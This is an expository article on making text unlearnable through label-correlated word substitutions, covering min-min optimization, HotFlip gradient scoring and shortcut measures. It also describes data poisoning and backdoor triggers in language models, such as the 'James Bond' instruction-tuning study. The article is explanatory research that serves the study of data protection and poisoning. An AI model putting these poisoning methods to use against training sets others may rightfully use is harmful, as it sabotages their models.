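# How label-correlated word substitutions make text unlearnable

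## Background: shortcuts, data poisoning and unlearnable data

Unlearnable text is text altered so that a machine-learning model trained on it performs badly on ordinary text. The alteration can be as small as one word per document, provided that the choice of word depends on the document's label, the category the model has to predict. If one set of words goes into positive film reviews and a different set into negative ones, a model can get every training label right from those words alone, without learning how reviewers express praise or complaint. Researchers developed the idea in its present form for photographs in 2021 and applied it to text in 2023. They usually present it as a defence for people who publish their writing online and do not want others to train models on it, though the same edits could sabotage a model that someone has every right to train.

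### How a text classifier learns

Most of the research concerns text classification, which *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) describes as assigning predefined categories to documents. For example, a classifier might label a film review as positive or negative, or a news article as sports or business. A neural network computes with numbers, so it first turns each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents the word. It then uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each possible label.

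The training loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ of a text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A model's loss on a text is about 0.69 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when it gives it 0.99. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) changed slightly, and each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The search for substitute words depends on applying the same calculation to the input, which shows how the loss would change if a word's embedding changed.

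For a task of this kind, practitioners now usually take a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large body of general text, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset. To check the result, they split their data at random into a training set and a test set, and train only on the first. The random split makes the two sets statistically alike, so a high test score shows that the model can handle new examples of the same kind, but not which features of the text it relied on.

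### Shortcuts, natural and planted

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task itself. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) give a naturally occurring example from film reviews. They trained a simple classifier that assigns a single weight to each word on sentences from the reviews. Like "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", "Spielberg" received a strong positive weight, because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. The surname of the action-film actor Steven Seagal received a stronger negative weight than "failure".

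Wang and Culotta call a word's link to the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label. They look for evidence by comparing sentences with similar contexts. A sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" and one about a film "under the direction of kevin" are both positive, so the name, which expresses no opinion, makes no difference. But "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters.

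A classifier can rely on "Spielberg" without losing accuracy on a random test split, because the name goes with good reviews there too. But it goes wrong on negative reviews of his films. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differs systematically from it. One of the paper's examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part by a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, but its performance was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

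Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, planted a shortcut on purpose. In one version they ended every negative film review in the training set with "@" and every positive one with "!", so that "This isn't a new idea." became "This isn't a new idea@". A classifier can then label the whole training set from the last character, while a human reader would probably take the change for a typo.

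This planted symbol does not quite fit the definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, because a model that relies on it fails even on an ordinary test set of clean reviews, which lack the symbol. (The field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out.) Someone who collects the altered reviews and holds some of them out as a test set will get a high score, since the held-out reviews end in the same symbols. They will see the failure only if they test on clean text.

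### What makes data unlearnable

Unlearnable examples are training data altered, without changing the labels, so that models trained on them do poorly on clean test data. The owner of a dataset of texts and labels $(x_i, y_i)$ publishes $(x_i', y_i)$ instead, where $x_i'$ is a slightly altered version of $x_i$. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) also requires that the model fit the altered training data well and that the altered texts keep their meaning. Without the requirement on meaning, an owner could publish gibberish. The name is slightly misleading, because a model does learn something from such data, but what it learns is of no use on other text.

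The usual measure is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that the trained model labels correctly. The lower it is, the better the alteration has worked. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, put the aim as a probability. For a model $f_\theta$ trained on the altered data and a clean test set $D_t$, the owner wants

$$\Pr[\,\text{score}(f_\theta; D_t) \le \tau\,] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

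with both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ as small as possible, whatever training method the other side uses. In practice a researcher can try only a limited number of models and methods. A dataset that defeats five models may still be learnable for a sixth.

### Backdoors, false labels and machine unlearning

Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns. Unlearnable examples are one kind of data poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues treat "availability poisoning" as another name for them. Better-known kinds of poisoning have different effects.

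A backdoor makes a model fail only when a particular trigger appears. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger. They added between 20 and 400 negative texts that mentioned James Bond, labelled "positive", to the training data of language models. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters then misclassified nearly all negative texts containing the phrase, on thirteen tasks they had not been trained on. Accuracy on other texts stayed the same. This suits an attacker, because ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor, but it doesn't help an owner who wants the data to be worthless for training.

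The Bond examples also relied on false labels. Anyone who reads "I hate Joe Biden" next to the label "positive" can spot the problem, and a trainer can fix it by relabeling the data. Wan and colleagues therefore also built poison examples with correct labels, which human inspectors can miss and which can keep working even if the trainer supplies new labels. Unlearnable text has the same advantage. A trainer who relabels the reviews ending in "@" will mark them negative again, so the symbol will still predict the label.

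Machine unlearning has a similar name, but it removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already been trained on it. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model trained without that data. The surest method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, which takes a lot of computation. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that unlearning also requires access to the model and the cooperation of its developer. Making text unlearnable requires neither, because the owner alters the text before publishing it.

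### The owner and the trainer

Papers on unlearnable text usually assume a data owner who publishes altered text and a trainer, outside the owner's control, who collects it. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the owner may be posting answers on a public forum or may have to disclose clinical records to a third party. In both cases, the owner agrees to people reading the text but not to models being trained on it. The owner can edit the text freely and test it on publicly available models before release, but cannot change it afterwards. The owner also does not know which model the trainer will use or how the trainer will fine-tune it.

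The trainer has more freedom. Zhao and colleagues assume that the trainer can choose any model and training method, may suspect that the text is protected, and can rewrite it and mix it with clean text from elsewhere. The trainer lacks only the unaltered text. Because the trainer acts after the owner publishes the text, the alteration has to withstand countermeasures developed after publication.

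Java and colleagues connect the scenario to laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and present their method as a technical way for people to control their own online data, but the technique does not depend on that purpose. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* that unlearnable examples and poisoning attacks work by similar mechanisms but are applied differently. Wan and colleagues describe organisations that build training sets from text submitted by outside users. A contributor who wanted to spoil such a training set could submit reviews ending in "@" as easily as a private person could post them. Whether the edit counts as protection or sabotage depends on whose text it is and who has permission to train on it.

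### The founding idea: noise that lowers the loss

The method goes back to *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to images. Researchers already knew that adversarial noise, a change too faint for a person to notice, could raise a trained model's loss on an image and make the model misclassify it. Huang and colleagues instead added faint noise that brings the loss close to zero during training. Gradient descent changes a model in response to its errors, so the model learns almost nothing from an image with almost no loss.

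To find this noise they solved a problem with two nested minimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta_i$ for the noise added to image $i$, and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any pixel, which is 8 on a scale of 255. The procedure trains a model for a few steps, then holds it fixed and adjusts the noise to lower the loss further, and repeats until the model makes hardly any errors on the noisy images. This is min-min optimization, since both steps lower the same loss. Adversarial training, a standard way of hardening models, is instead a min-max problem, in which the noise raises the loss while the model lowers it.

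Huang and colleagues tested the noise in two forms, a separate pattern for each image and a single pattern shared by every image of a class. With separate patterns, only error-minimizing noise stopped the model from learning, while random and adversarial noise failed. With a shared pattern, even random noise largely prevented learning, although a trainer could get around it by stopping early. This is perhaps the paper's most relevant result for text, because it suggests that an alteration consistently linked to a label can impair learning even without careful optimization. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) later described error-minimizing noise as an easily learned texture that acts as a shortcut.

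The main result was on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 94.77% clean test accuracy after training on the original images and 19.93% after training on images with individual noise. Guessing would give 10%. That network started from random parameters, and the protection was weaker when *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs. It reached 61.82% after training on images protected by the same method, against 84.10% after training on clean ones.

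The 2021 paper already reported weaknesses. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 79%, and mixing in clean images raised it further. With individual noise on 80% of the training images, the network scored 86.85%, slightly above the 84.30% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. The altered images had contributed little, as a private owner would want, but they had not damaged the model, so they would not have helped a saboteur. Protection worked better when it covered everything in a class. In a face-recognition test, Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 out of more than 10,000 people. The system recognised clean photographs of those 50 with 16% accuracy, compared with 86% for everyone else.

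### Datasets used in the text experiments

Five datasets recur in the work on text.

- SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews with human judgements of their sentiment, positive or negative, as *GLUE* (2018) describes it.
- AG-News consists of the titles and short descriptions of news articles in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) gives its size as 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles, divided equally among the classes.
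- SQuAD is a question-answering dataset by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. It has no class labels. The model has to mark the stretch of the passage that answers the question.
- IMDb, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, all strongly positive or strongly negative.
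- Natural Instructions Polarity is a selection that Java and colleagues made from the more than 1,600 tasks collected by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Models train on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting toxic comments, and take their test on eighteen others, so a good score requires them to carry what they learned over to new tasks.

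## How the substitute words are found

Li and colleagues adapted min-min optimization to text by keeping the image method's alternation between training a network and altering its data, but they had to change how the data is altered. Noise on an image can grow gradually because pixels are numbers, and each optimization step can shift them slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. No English word lies one hundredth of the way from "charming" to "lovely", so the search has to replace one whole word with another, and gradient descent alone can't choose the replacement.

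Changes to words are also easier to see than changes to pixels. Huang and colleagues kept their noise invisible by limiting how much each pixel could change, but swapping one word can ruin a short sentence. Li and colleagues give the example of "I love you" turning into "I the you".

They define a change to a text as a pair $(p, s)$, where $p$ is a position in the text and $s$ is the substitute word that goes there. Each text gets one such pair, and its label and length stay the same. The min-min problem then becomes

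$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{(p_i,\, s_i)} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i \circ (p_i, s_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i \circ (p_i, s_i)$ stands for text $i$ after the swap. The inner minimisation picks an error-minimizing substitution for each text, and the outer one trains the network on the altered texts.

### The training loop

The search needs a network whose loss it can lower. For the two classification datasets, SST-2 and AG-News, Li and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, updating a summary of what it has read. It had about 3.8 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the standard version of BERT. For SQuAD, they used BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), a question-answering network with about 2.5 million parameters. For each word in the passage, BiDAF computes the probability that the answer starts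 there and the probability that it ends there. Its loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct start and end positions.

The outer algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure the network's score on clean test data. If the score is no higher than at the previous check, stop and return the current substitutions.
2. Otherwise, hold the network fixed and search for a new substitution for each text that the next $M$ training steps will use.
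3. Put the substitutions into the texts, train the network on them for $M$ steps, and go back to step 1.

The loop always produces at least one set of substitutions, because the first check has no earlier score to compare with. It makes this first set using an untrained network, whose parameters are still random except for the word embeddings, which Li and colleagues took from the pretrained GloVe collection. It makes each later set after the network has trained for another $M$ steps on altered text.

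Li and colleagues set $M$ to 30 for classification and 10 for SQuAD, where the texts are longer and each batch holds more of them. A large $M$ takes a lot of computation, because each renewal has to find a substitution for every text in the next $M$ batches. With a small $M$, the network may change so little between checks that its test score stalls and the loop ends too early.

The researchers added the stopping rule to save computation. It depends on the network's score on clean data, whereas the image method uses the network's errors on the altered training data. They take a stalled score as a sign that the substitutions work, but acknowledge that it can also mean the network has had too little training. The rule also requires clean labelled test data, which someone protecting a few of their own posts may not have.

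### Scoring every swap at once

Finding the best substitution for even one sentence means choosing among many candidates. The average SST-2 sentence has 19 words. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on attacks against text classifiers, reports an SST-2 vocabulary of 17,356 words. With that vocabulary, a 19-word sentence has about 330,000 possible single-word swaps. Running the network once for each swap would give its exact loss, but would be far too slow for thousands of sentences.

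Li and colleagues instead estimate all the losses from a single gradient. The technique comes from *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used it for the opposite purpose, to find the change that would raise a trained classifier's loss the most and so make it fail. Their main target was a network that reads text character by character. In a news item about the 100th birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

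HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place reserved for that character and a 0 everywhere else. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ then means taking 1 away from the entry for $a$ and adding 1 to the entry for $b$. If $J$ is the loss, the estimated effect of the change is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes its derivatives for every possible character at each position. The best change is the one with the largest difference between the new character's derivative and the old one's. When Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted several changes in the same text, they repeated the calculation after each one and kept the most promising combinations. Li and colleagues make only one change per text, so they need to do the calculation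 only once.

The same calculation works for words. A network looks up each word's embedding in a large matrix $E$, which has one row per vocabulary word. By the chain rule, the derivative for a word's one-hot entry is the dot product of that word's embedding with the gradient at its position. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $p$, $e_{w_p}$ the embedding of the word now there, and $e_s$ the embedding of the substitute. HotFlip's difference then becomes

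$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e_s - e_{w_p})^\top g_p$$

This first-order approximation assumes that the loss keeps its current slope from the old word's embedding to the new one's.

Li and colleagues want the loss to fall, so they look for the lowest value instead of the highest. Their inner algorithm handles one text at a time. It runs the text forward and backward through the network and collects the gradients into a matrix $G$, with one row for each of the text's $T$ positions. It then multiplies this matrix by the embeddings of all $n$ vocabulary words:

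$$A = G E^\top$$

The result is a table with $T$ rows and $n$ columns, containing one score for every pair of position and substitute. The algorithm sorts the pairs from lowest score to highest and takes the first pair that meets its constraints, such as a limit on how far the substitute's meaning may differ from the original word's.

### The original word's missing term

Each entry in this table is $e_s^\top g_p$. HotFlip's estimate also subtracts $e_{w_p}^\top g_p$, the contribution of the word already in place, but Li and colleagues' printed formula omits this term. The omission doesn't change the ranking of candidates for a single position, because the same number would be subtracted from each. But the algorithm ranks candidates for all positions in one list, and the missing term differs between positions, so omitting it can change the order.

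The ranking can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers, a text has two positions open to change, and the candidate substitute has the embedding $(-1, 1)$.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g_p$ | (0.4, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| Original word's embedding $e_{w_p}$ | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0) |
| Printed score $e_s^\top g_p$ | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Original word's term $e_{w_p}^\top g_p$ | 0.06 | −0.9 |
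| Estimated loss change | −0.66 | −0.1 |

The algorithm as printed would put the substitute at position 2, which has the lower printed score. But the word already there has a term of −0.9, so replacing it would lower the loss by only about 0.1, while the same substitute at position 1 would lower it by about 0.66. Choosing by the printed score can even lead to a swap that should raise the loss. If the original word at position 2 had the embedding $(-1.2, 0)$, the printed score would still be −1.0, but the estimated change in loss would be +0.2.

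Requiring the substitute to resemble the original word can make the problem worse, because it brings their embeddings, and therefore their terms, closer together. A pair can then rank near the top mainly because the original word already had a low term, which is a poor reason to replace it.

The formula probably came from work in which the omission was harmless. The 2021 paper on attacks uses the same score to find trigger words, a few words that make a classifier give a chosen wrong label when added to the start of any text. The triggers occupy fixed places, so the score only has to compare words for one place at a time. Another precedent is the code that Wallace, Stern and Song wrote for attacking machine-translation systems. Li and colleagues cite their 2020 paper. The file *all_attack_utils.py* multiplies gradients by embeddings without subtracting anything, but by default it keeps the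 500 best candidates for each position separately, then inserts them into the text one by one to compute the actual losses. Li and colleagues' published algorithm has no such check and returns the first acceptable pair on the list.

Zhao and colleagues include the subtraction when they restate the method, but their formula chooses a word for a given position, so it selects the same word with or without the subtraction. Neither paper shows which version produced the 2023 substitutions. If the program used the printed score, the search would have missed better swaps in some texts, but the training results would still hold because they measure what happened with the words the search chose.

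With both versions, most of the classification substitutions fell near the end of the text. Both versions favour positions with large gradients, and an LSTM's final summary usually depends most on the last words it reads, which may explain the pattern. In SQuAD, every substitution fell within one word of the answer.

### How accurate the estimates are

A word swap is a large jump, so the slope of the loss at the old word may not predict the loss at the new one well. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change on SST-2. They report one result for an untrained LSTM and two for an LSTM that had already learned to rely on a fixed symbol added to each class.

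| Network | Loss on original text | Loss on altered text | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| LSTM trained with fixed symbols | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| LSTM trained with fixed symbols | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign but are much too small. The actual fall in loss was about 25 times the estimate for the untrained network, and about 300 and 11 times the estimate in the other two cases. The search uses the estimates only to rank candidates, so these errors may not matter much, but the comparison doesn't test the ranking. Testing it would require computing the exact loss of many candidates for the same text and seeing how close the chosen one came to the best.

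HotFlip provides some indirect evidence that the ranking is useful. On AG-News, Ebrahimi and colleagues made a character-level classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles they attacked, with at least 90% confidence, by changing no more than a tenth of the characters in each. That classifier was fully trained and the search could make many changes per text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to one swap on an untrained LSTM.

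In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues warn that the gradient for a single example may be unreliable, because a tiny change to the input can sometimes flip a network's prediction. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten slightly altered copies of the text's embeddings. The 2023 method takes one gradient per text, so similar averaging could steady its estimates. Another remedy would be to recompute the exact loss for the top few hundred candidates, as the translation code allows, which would also correct for the missing term.

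The untrained network's loss of 0.6931 means that it was guessing between the two labels. After the swap, it gave the correct label a probability of about 0.505. The substitution lowered the loss by only about 1% when the search chose the word, whereas the noise in the image method brought the loss close to zero. If text altered in this way is unlearnable, the reason must lie in what happens once training begins.

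### Keeping the meaning, and what it costs

Li and colleagues try to preserve meaning by limiting how far a substitute may be from the original word, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For SST-2 they require a similarity of at least 0.5, a threshold they took from earlier work on adversarial text. In question answering they also leave the answer unchanged.

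A threshold of 0.5 is loose enough to allow "award-winning" to replace "charming", which keeps the praise but changes the claim. In another SST-2 sentence, which praises a film's "humor and lightness", "commander-in-chief" replaced "lightness". Li and colleagues accept that their substitutions can change what a text means.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 changed the substitute for "charming" to "lovely", a near-synonym. But the search ran much more slowly, because it had to reject most of the high-ranking candidates, and the resulting text was harder to make unlearnable. A strict threshold also forces more variety in the substitutes, since near-synonyms of "charming" can't replace "plot" or "director". The same few words can then no longer appear across a whole class, and much of the method's effect turned out to come from that repetition.

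Ebrahimi and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they adapted HotFlip from characters to words. They required each substitute to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" or swapping a word for another form of itself. With these rules, they could change a sentiment classifier's prediction on only 41 sentences, 2% of the SST test sentences it had labelled correctly. Their swaps were mild, such as "terrific" for "good". Making text unlearnable is easier in one respect, because each substitution only has to resemble those in other texts with the same label, rather than change a prediction by itself.

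For AG-News and SQuAD, Li and colleagues dropped the similarity constraint because acceptable substitutes were harder to find and the search ran much more slowly than on SST-2. They also argue that one word is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text, and texts average 43 words in AG-News and more than 100 in SQuAD. Their argument is reasonable as a general rule, but a single word can still reverse a claim or name the wrong country, and readers can easily spot an unrelated word in a 43-word news summary.

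Even without the constraint, making one set of substitutions on a single consumer graphics card took about 4 hours for AG-News and more than 10 hours for SQuAD. Li and colleagues had already cut AG-News to the first 3,200 articles and SQuAD to the first 1,000 question-answer pairs. If each set of substitutions covered the whole sample, the search took about 4.5 seconds per article and more than half a minute per question. At that rate, AG-News's full 120,000 training articles would take about 150 hours.

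A better program could probably reduce this. The published algorithm sorts every candidate, which makes sense when it may have to reject many of them. For AG-News it applies no similarity test, so it could take the lowest score in the table without sorting.

### The first set works best

The loop stopped early on all three datasets, after producing three successive sets of substitutions for AG-News and two each for SST-2 and SQuAD. Li and colleagues applied each set in turn to the clean training data, trained a network on the result, and measured its performance on clean test data throughout training. They used the same types of network that had guided the search, the LSTM for classification and BiDAF for question answering.

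The first set, made on an untrained network, was enough to make the text unlearnable on all three datasets. On SST-2 and AG-News it was more effective than the last set. This is surprising, because alternating between training and altering is meant to improve the substitutions as the network develops. The stopping rule should also have favoured the last set, since the loop ends only when training on that set fails to raise the network's clean test score.

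The likely explanation lies in how consistently the search chose its words. In the first sets, no substitute word appeared in more than one class, and a handful of words accounted for most of the swaps. The mathematics of an untrained classifier suggests why. Take a task with two labels, and let $z$ be the network's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". If $q$ is the probability it gives to "positive", the gradient of the loss at a position is

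$$g_p = -(1-q)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{w_p}} \;\text{ for a positive text,} \qquad g_p = q\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_{w_p}} \;\text{ for a negative one.}$$

An untrained network cannot yet tell the labels apart, so $q$ is close to 0.5 and the two expressions differ only in sign. It also has not learned how words combine, so its response to a word probably depends little on the rest of the text, and the derivative of $z$ then points in roughly the same direction in every text. The words furthest along that direction get the lowest scores in positive texts, and the words furthest in the opposite direction get the lowest scores in negative texts. The search therefore keeps choosing the same few words for each label, even though it treats every text separately.

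As the network trains, its gradients start to depend on the particular text, so the substitute words become more varied and the classes begin to share them. Each later swap may suit its own text better, but the swaps as a whole predict the label less reliably. The first set of swaps is therefore close to the class-wide noise that Huang and colleagues tested on images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the outer loop "may be unnecessary". If they are right, an owner can skip the repeated training and the clean test data, and make one pass over the texts with an untrained network. The experiments support this, but only for short loops. With $M$ at 30, the network had trained for only 30 steps when it produced the last SST-2 set, and for 60 when it produced the last AG-News set. For SQuAD, it had trained for 10. The experiments compare an untrained network with a barely trained one, so substitutions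 made with a fully trained network might do better or worse.

The small samples are another limitation. The AG-News network trained on 3,200 articles, less than 3% of the full training set. On SQuAD, models trained on altered text did worse than those trained on clean text, but Li and colleagues say that 1,000 questions are too few to train a good model even on clean text. SST-2, which they did not cut down, provides the firmest evidence. They also tested the optimized words only on the types of network used to find them, and an owner who publishes text can't assume that a trainer will use a small LSTM.

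A low loss on one network may mean even less for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues argue that these models know so much from pretraining that training data can have a very low loss without harming them much. When Li and colleagues turned to larger pretrained models, they used fixed symbols instead of words found by search. They gave practical reasons: the search needs a known network and at least a batch of labelled texts, while most people publish one post at a time.

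## Measuring the shortcut: vocabulary overlap and token concentration

To find out why the substitutions made with an untrained network worked best, Li and colleagues examined the substitute words. A substitute word can reveal a label if it appears mainly in texts with that label and often enough for a model to learn the link. They measured these two properties separately. Vocabulary overlap measures how much the classes share substitute words, and token concentration measures how much a few words account for all the substitutions in a class.

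### Defining the measures

Let $B_i$ be the set of distinct substitute words used in class $i$. The vocabulary overlap of two classes is the Jaccard similarity of their sets:

$$J(B_i, B_j) = \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

Vocabulary overlap is the number of substitute words that both classes use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If one class uses "lovely", "warm" and "bright" and the other uses "bright", "dull" and "flat", they share one word out of five, so the overlap is 0.2. The overlap is 0 if the classes share no substitute words and 1 if their word lists are identical.

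For token concentration, let $n_i(w)$ be the number of texts in class $i$ that received the substitute word $w$, and $N_i$ the number of texts in the class. If $T_i$ is the set of the five most frequent substitute words, the concentration is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{w \in T_i} n_i(w)$$

A value of 0.9 means five words account for 90% of the swaps in that class. The value is always 1 if a class uses five words or fewer.

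With more than two classes, the overlaps for all pairs of classes have to be combined. Li and colleagues call their combined figure an average, but their printed formula sums the overlaps without dividing by the number of pairs. This makes no difference for SST-2, which has two classes and so only one pair. AG-News has four classes and six pairs, so if its published values were calculated with the printed formula, they need to be divided by six to give averages.

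### The published values

The table gives all the values that Li and colleagues report for the five sets of classification substitutions, along with the mean concentration across classes.

| Dataset and set | Vocabulary overlap | Token concentration by class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, first | 0 | World 0.99, Sports 0.96, Business 0.91, Science 1.00 | 0.965 |
| AG-News, second | 0.08 | World 0.88, Sports 1.00, Business 1.00, Science 0.91 | 0.948 |
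| AG-News, third | 0.12 | World 0.96, Sports 1.00, Business 0.92, Science 0.90 | 0.945 |
| SST-2, first | 0 | Negative 0.60, Positive 0.87 | 0.735 |
| SST-2, second | 0.36 | Negative 0.73, Positive 0.69 | 0.710 |

On both datasets, the first set was more effective and had lower vocabulary overlap. Concentration is much less clearly related to effectiveness. Mean concentration falls by only about 0.02 on each dataset, and it rises for some classes, such as negative reviews, where it goes from 0.60 to 0.73.

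Five sets are very little evidence, though. They give one comparison between a first and a last set on each dataset, and a measure unrelated to effectiveness would predict both correctly by chance a quarter of the time. If the AG-News figures are sums, the classes in its last set had an average overlap of only 0.02, which seems too little to explain a weaker effect. A better test would start from one set of substitutions, exchange a chosen share of the words between classes, and train a new model at each level of overlap.

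The swaps stayed concentrated on a few words as the network trained. Even in the last AG-News set, five words accounted for at least 90% of the swaps in every class. The main change was that the classes began to share words.

For the first sets, the two measures together indicate how well the substitute words predict the label. Consider a rule that labels an SST-2 review positive if its substitute is one of the five most common in the positive class, and negative otherwise. It labels 87% of the positive reviews correctly. It also labels every negative review correctly, because an overlap of 0 means that no negative review received any of those five words. Its average accuracy across the two classes is therefore 93.5%. On AG-News, a similar rule with five words each for World, Sports and Science, and Business as the default, averages almost 99%. The same calculation isn't possible for the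 later sets because the published figures don't include how often the classes used the words they shared.

### Where the substitutions fall

Li and colleagues measured each swap's position as a fraction of the text's length and found late positions in the classification datasets. If the swaps come late in every class, position alone does not reveal the label, so the shortcut in those datasets must be the choice of word.

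In SQuAD, the position of the swaps matters more, because they all lie within one word of the answer. Five substitute words accounted for 98% of the 1,000 examples, so a model could find most answers by looking for one of those words and marking the text beside it, without using the question. Vocabulary overlap does not apply, since there are no classes to compare. A more suitable measure would be the share of a substitute word's occurrences that are next to an answer. A word that is common elsewhere in the passages would score low, however often the search had chosen it.

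### When the two measures mislead

Three invented datasets show what can go wrong when either measure is used alone. Each has 100 negative and 100 positive texts, with one substitute per text.

In the "unique words" dataset, every text receives a different word, and the words are unrelated. In "mixed symbols", 95 negative texts receive "@" and 5 receive "!", while the positive texts have the opposite proportions. In "pure symbols", every negative text receives "@" and every positive text receives "!".

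| | Unique words | Mixed symbols | Pure symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token concentration | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information between substitute and label | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected accuracy on new texts, from the substitute alone | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Highest z-statistic of any substitute | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The unique words have a vocabulary overlap of 0, like Li and colleagues' most effective sets, but a model cannot apply what it learns about a unique word to other texts. The mixed symbols have the highest possible overlap, yet the symbol alone predicts the label 95% of the time. Token concentration distinguishes the unique words from the symbols, but it would still be 1 if each class used "@" and "!" equally often, which would make the symbols useless for predicting the label.

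An overlap of 0 with high concentration guarantees a strong shortcut, as in the first AG-News set. A high overlap is harder to interpret because Jaccard similarity counts each distinct word once, so five uses of "@" among the positive texts count as much as 95 would. One remedy is to weight words by frequency, dividing the sum of the smaller class counts for each word by the sum of the larger ones. For the mixed symbols, this gives 10/190, or about 0.05 instead of 1. The unweighted overlap of 0.36 in the second SST-2 set might come from rare words that barely weaken the shortcut or from common words that weaken it substantially.

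### Mutual information

Mutual information combines what overlap and concentration measure separately. For a substitute word $S$ and a label $Y$, it is

$$I(S;Y) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the substitute word. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. In the mixed-symbols dataset, knowing the symbol leaves

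$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty, so the symbol provides about 0.71 bits. If the symbols were independent of the label, the mutual information would be 0, even with a concentration of 1.

The unique words are still a problem. A word that occurs once always appears with a single label, so it scores a full bit even though the pairing is accidental. The same error will exaggerate the mutual information of any dataset with many rare substitutes.

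Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, faced this difficulty with a related measure. They call a token (a word or piece of a word) spurious for a label if the label's entropy, given that token, is far lower than it is for other tokens. They calculated this entropy for tokens in IMDb and in CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but left out tokens found in fewer than 50 texts. Most of the remaining tokens had high entropy, so a planted word that always goes with one label would stand out. But the cut-off would also exclude a planted word that appeared in only 40 texts.

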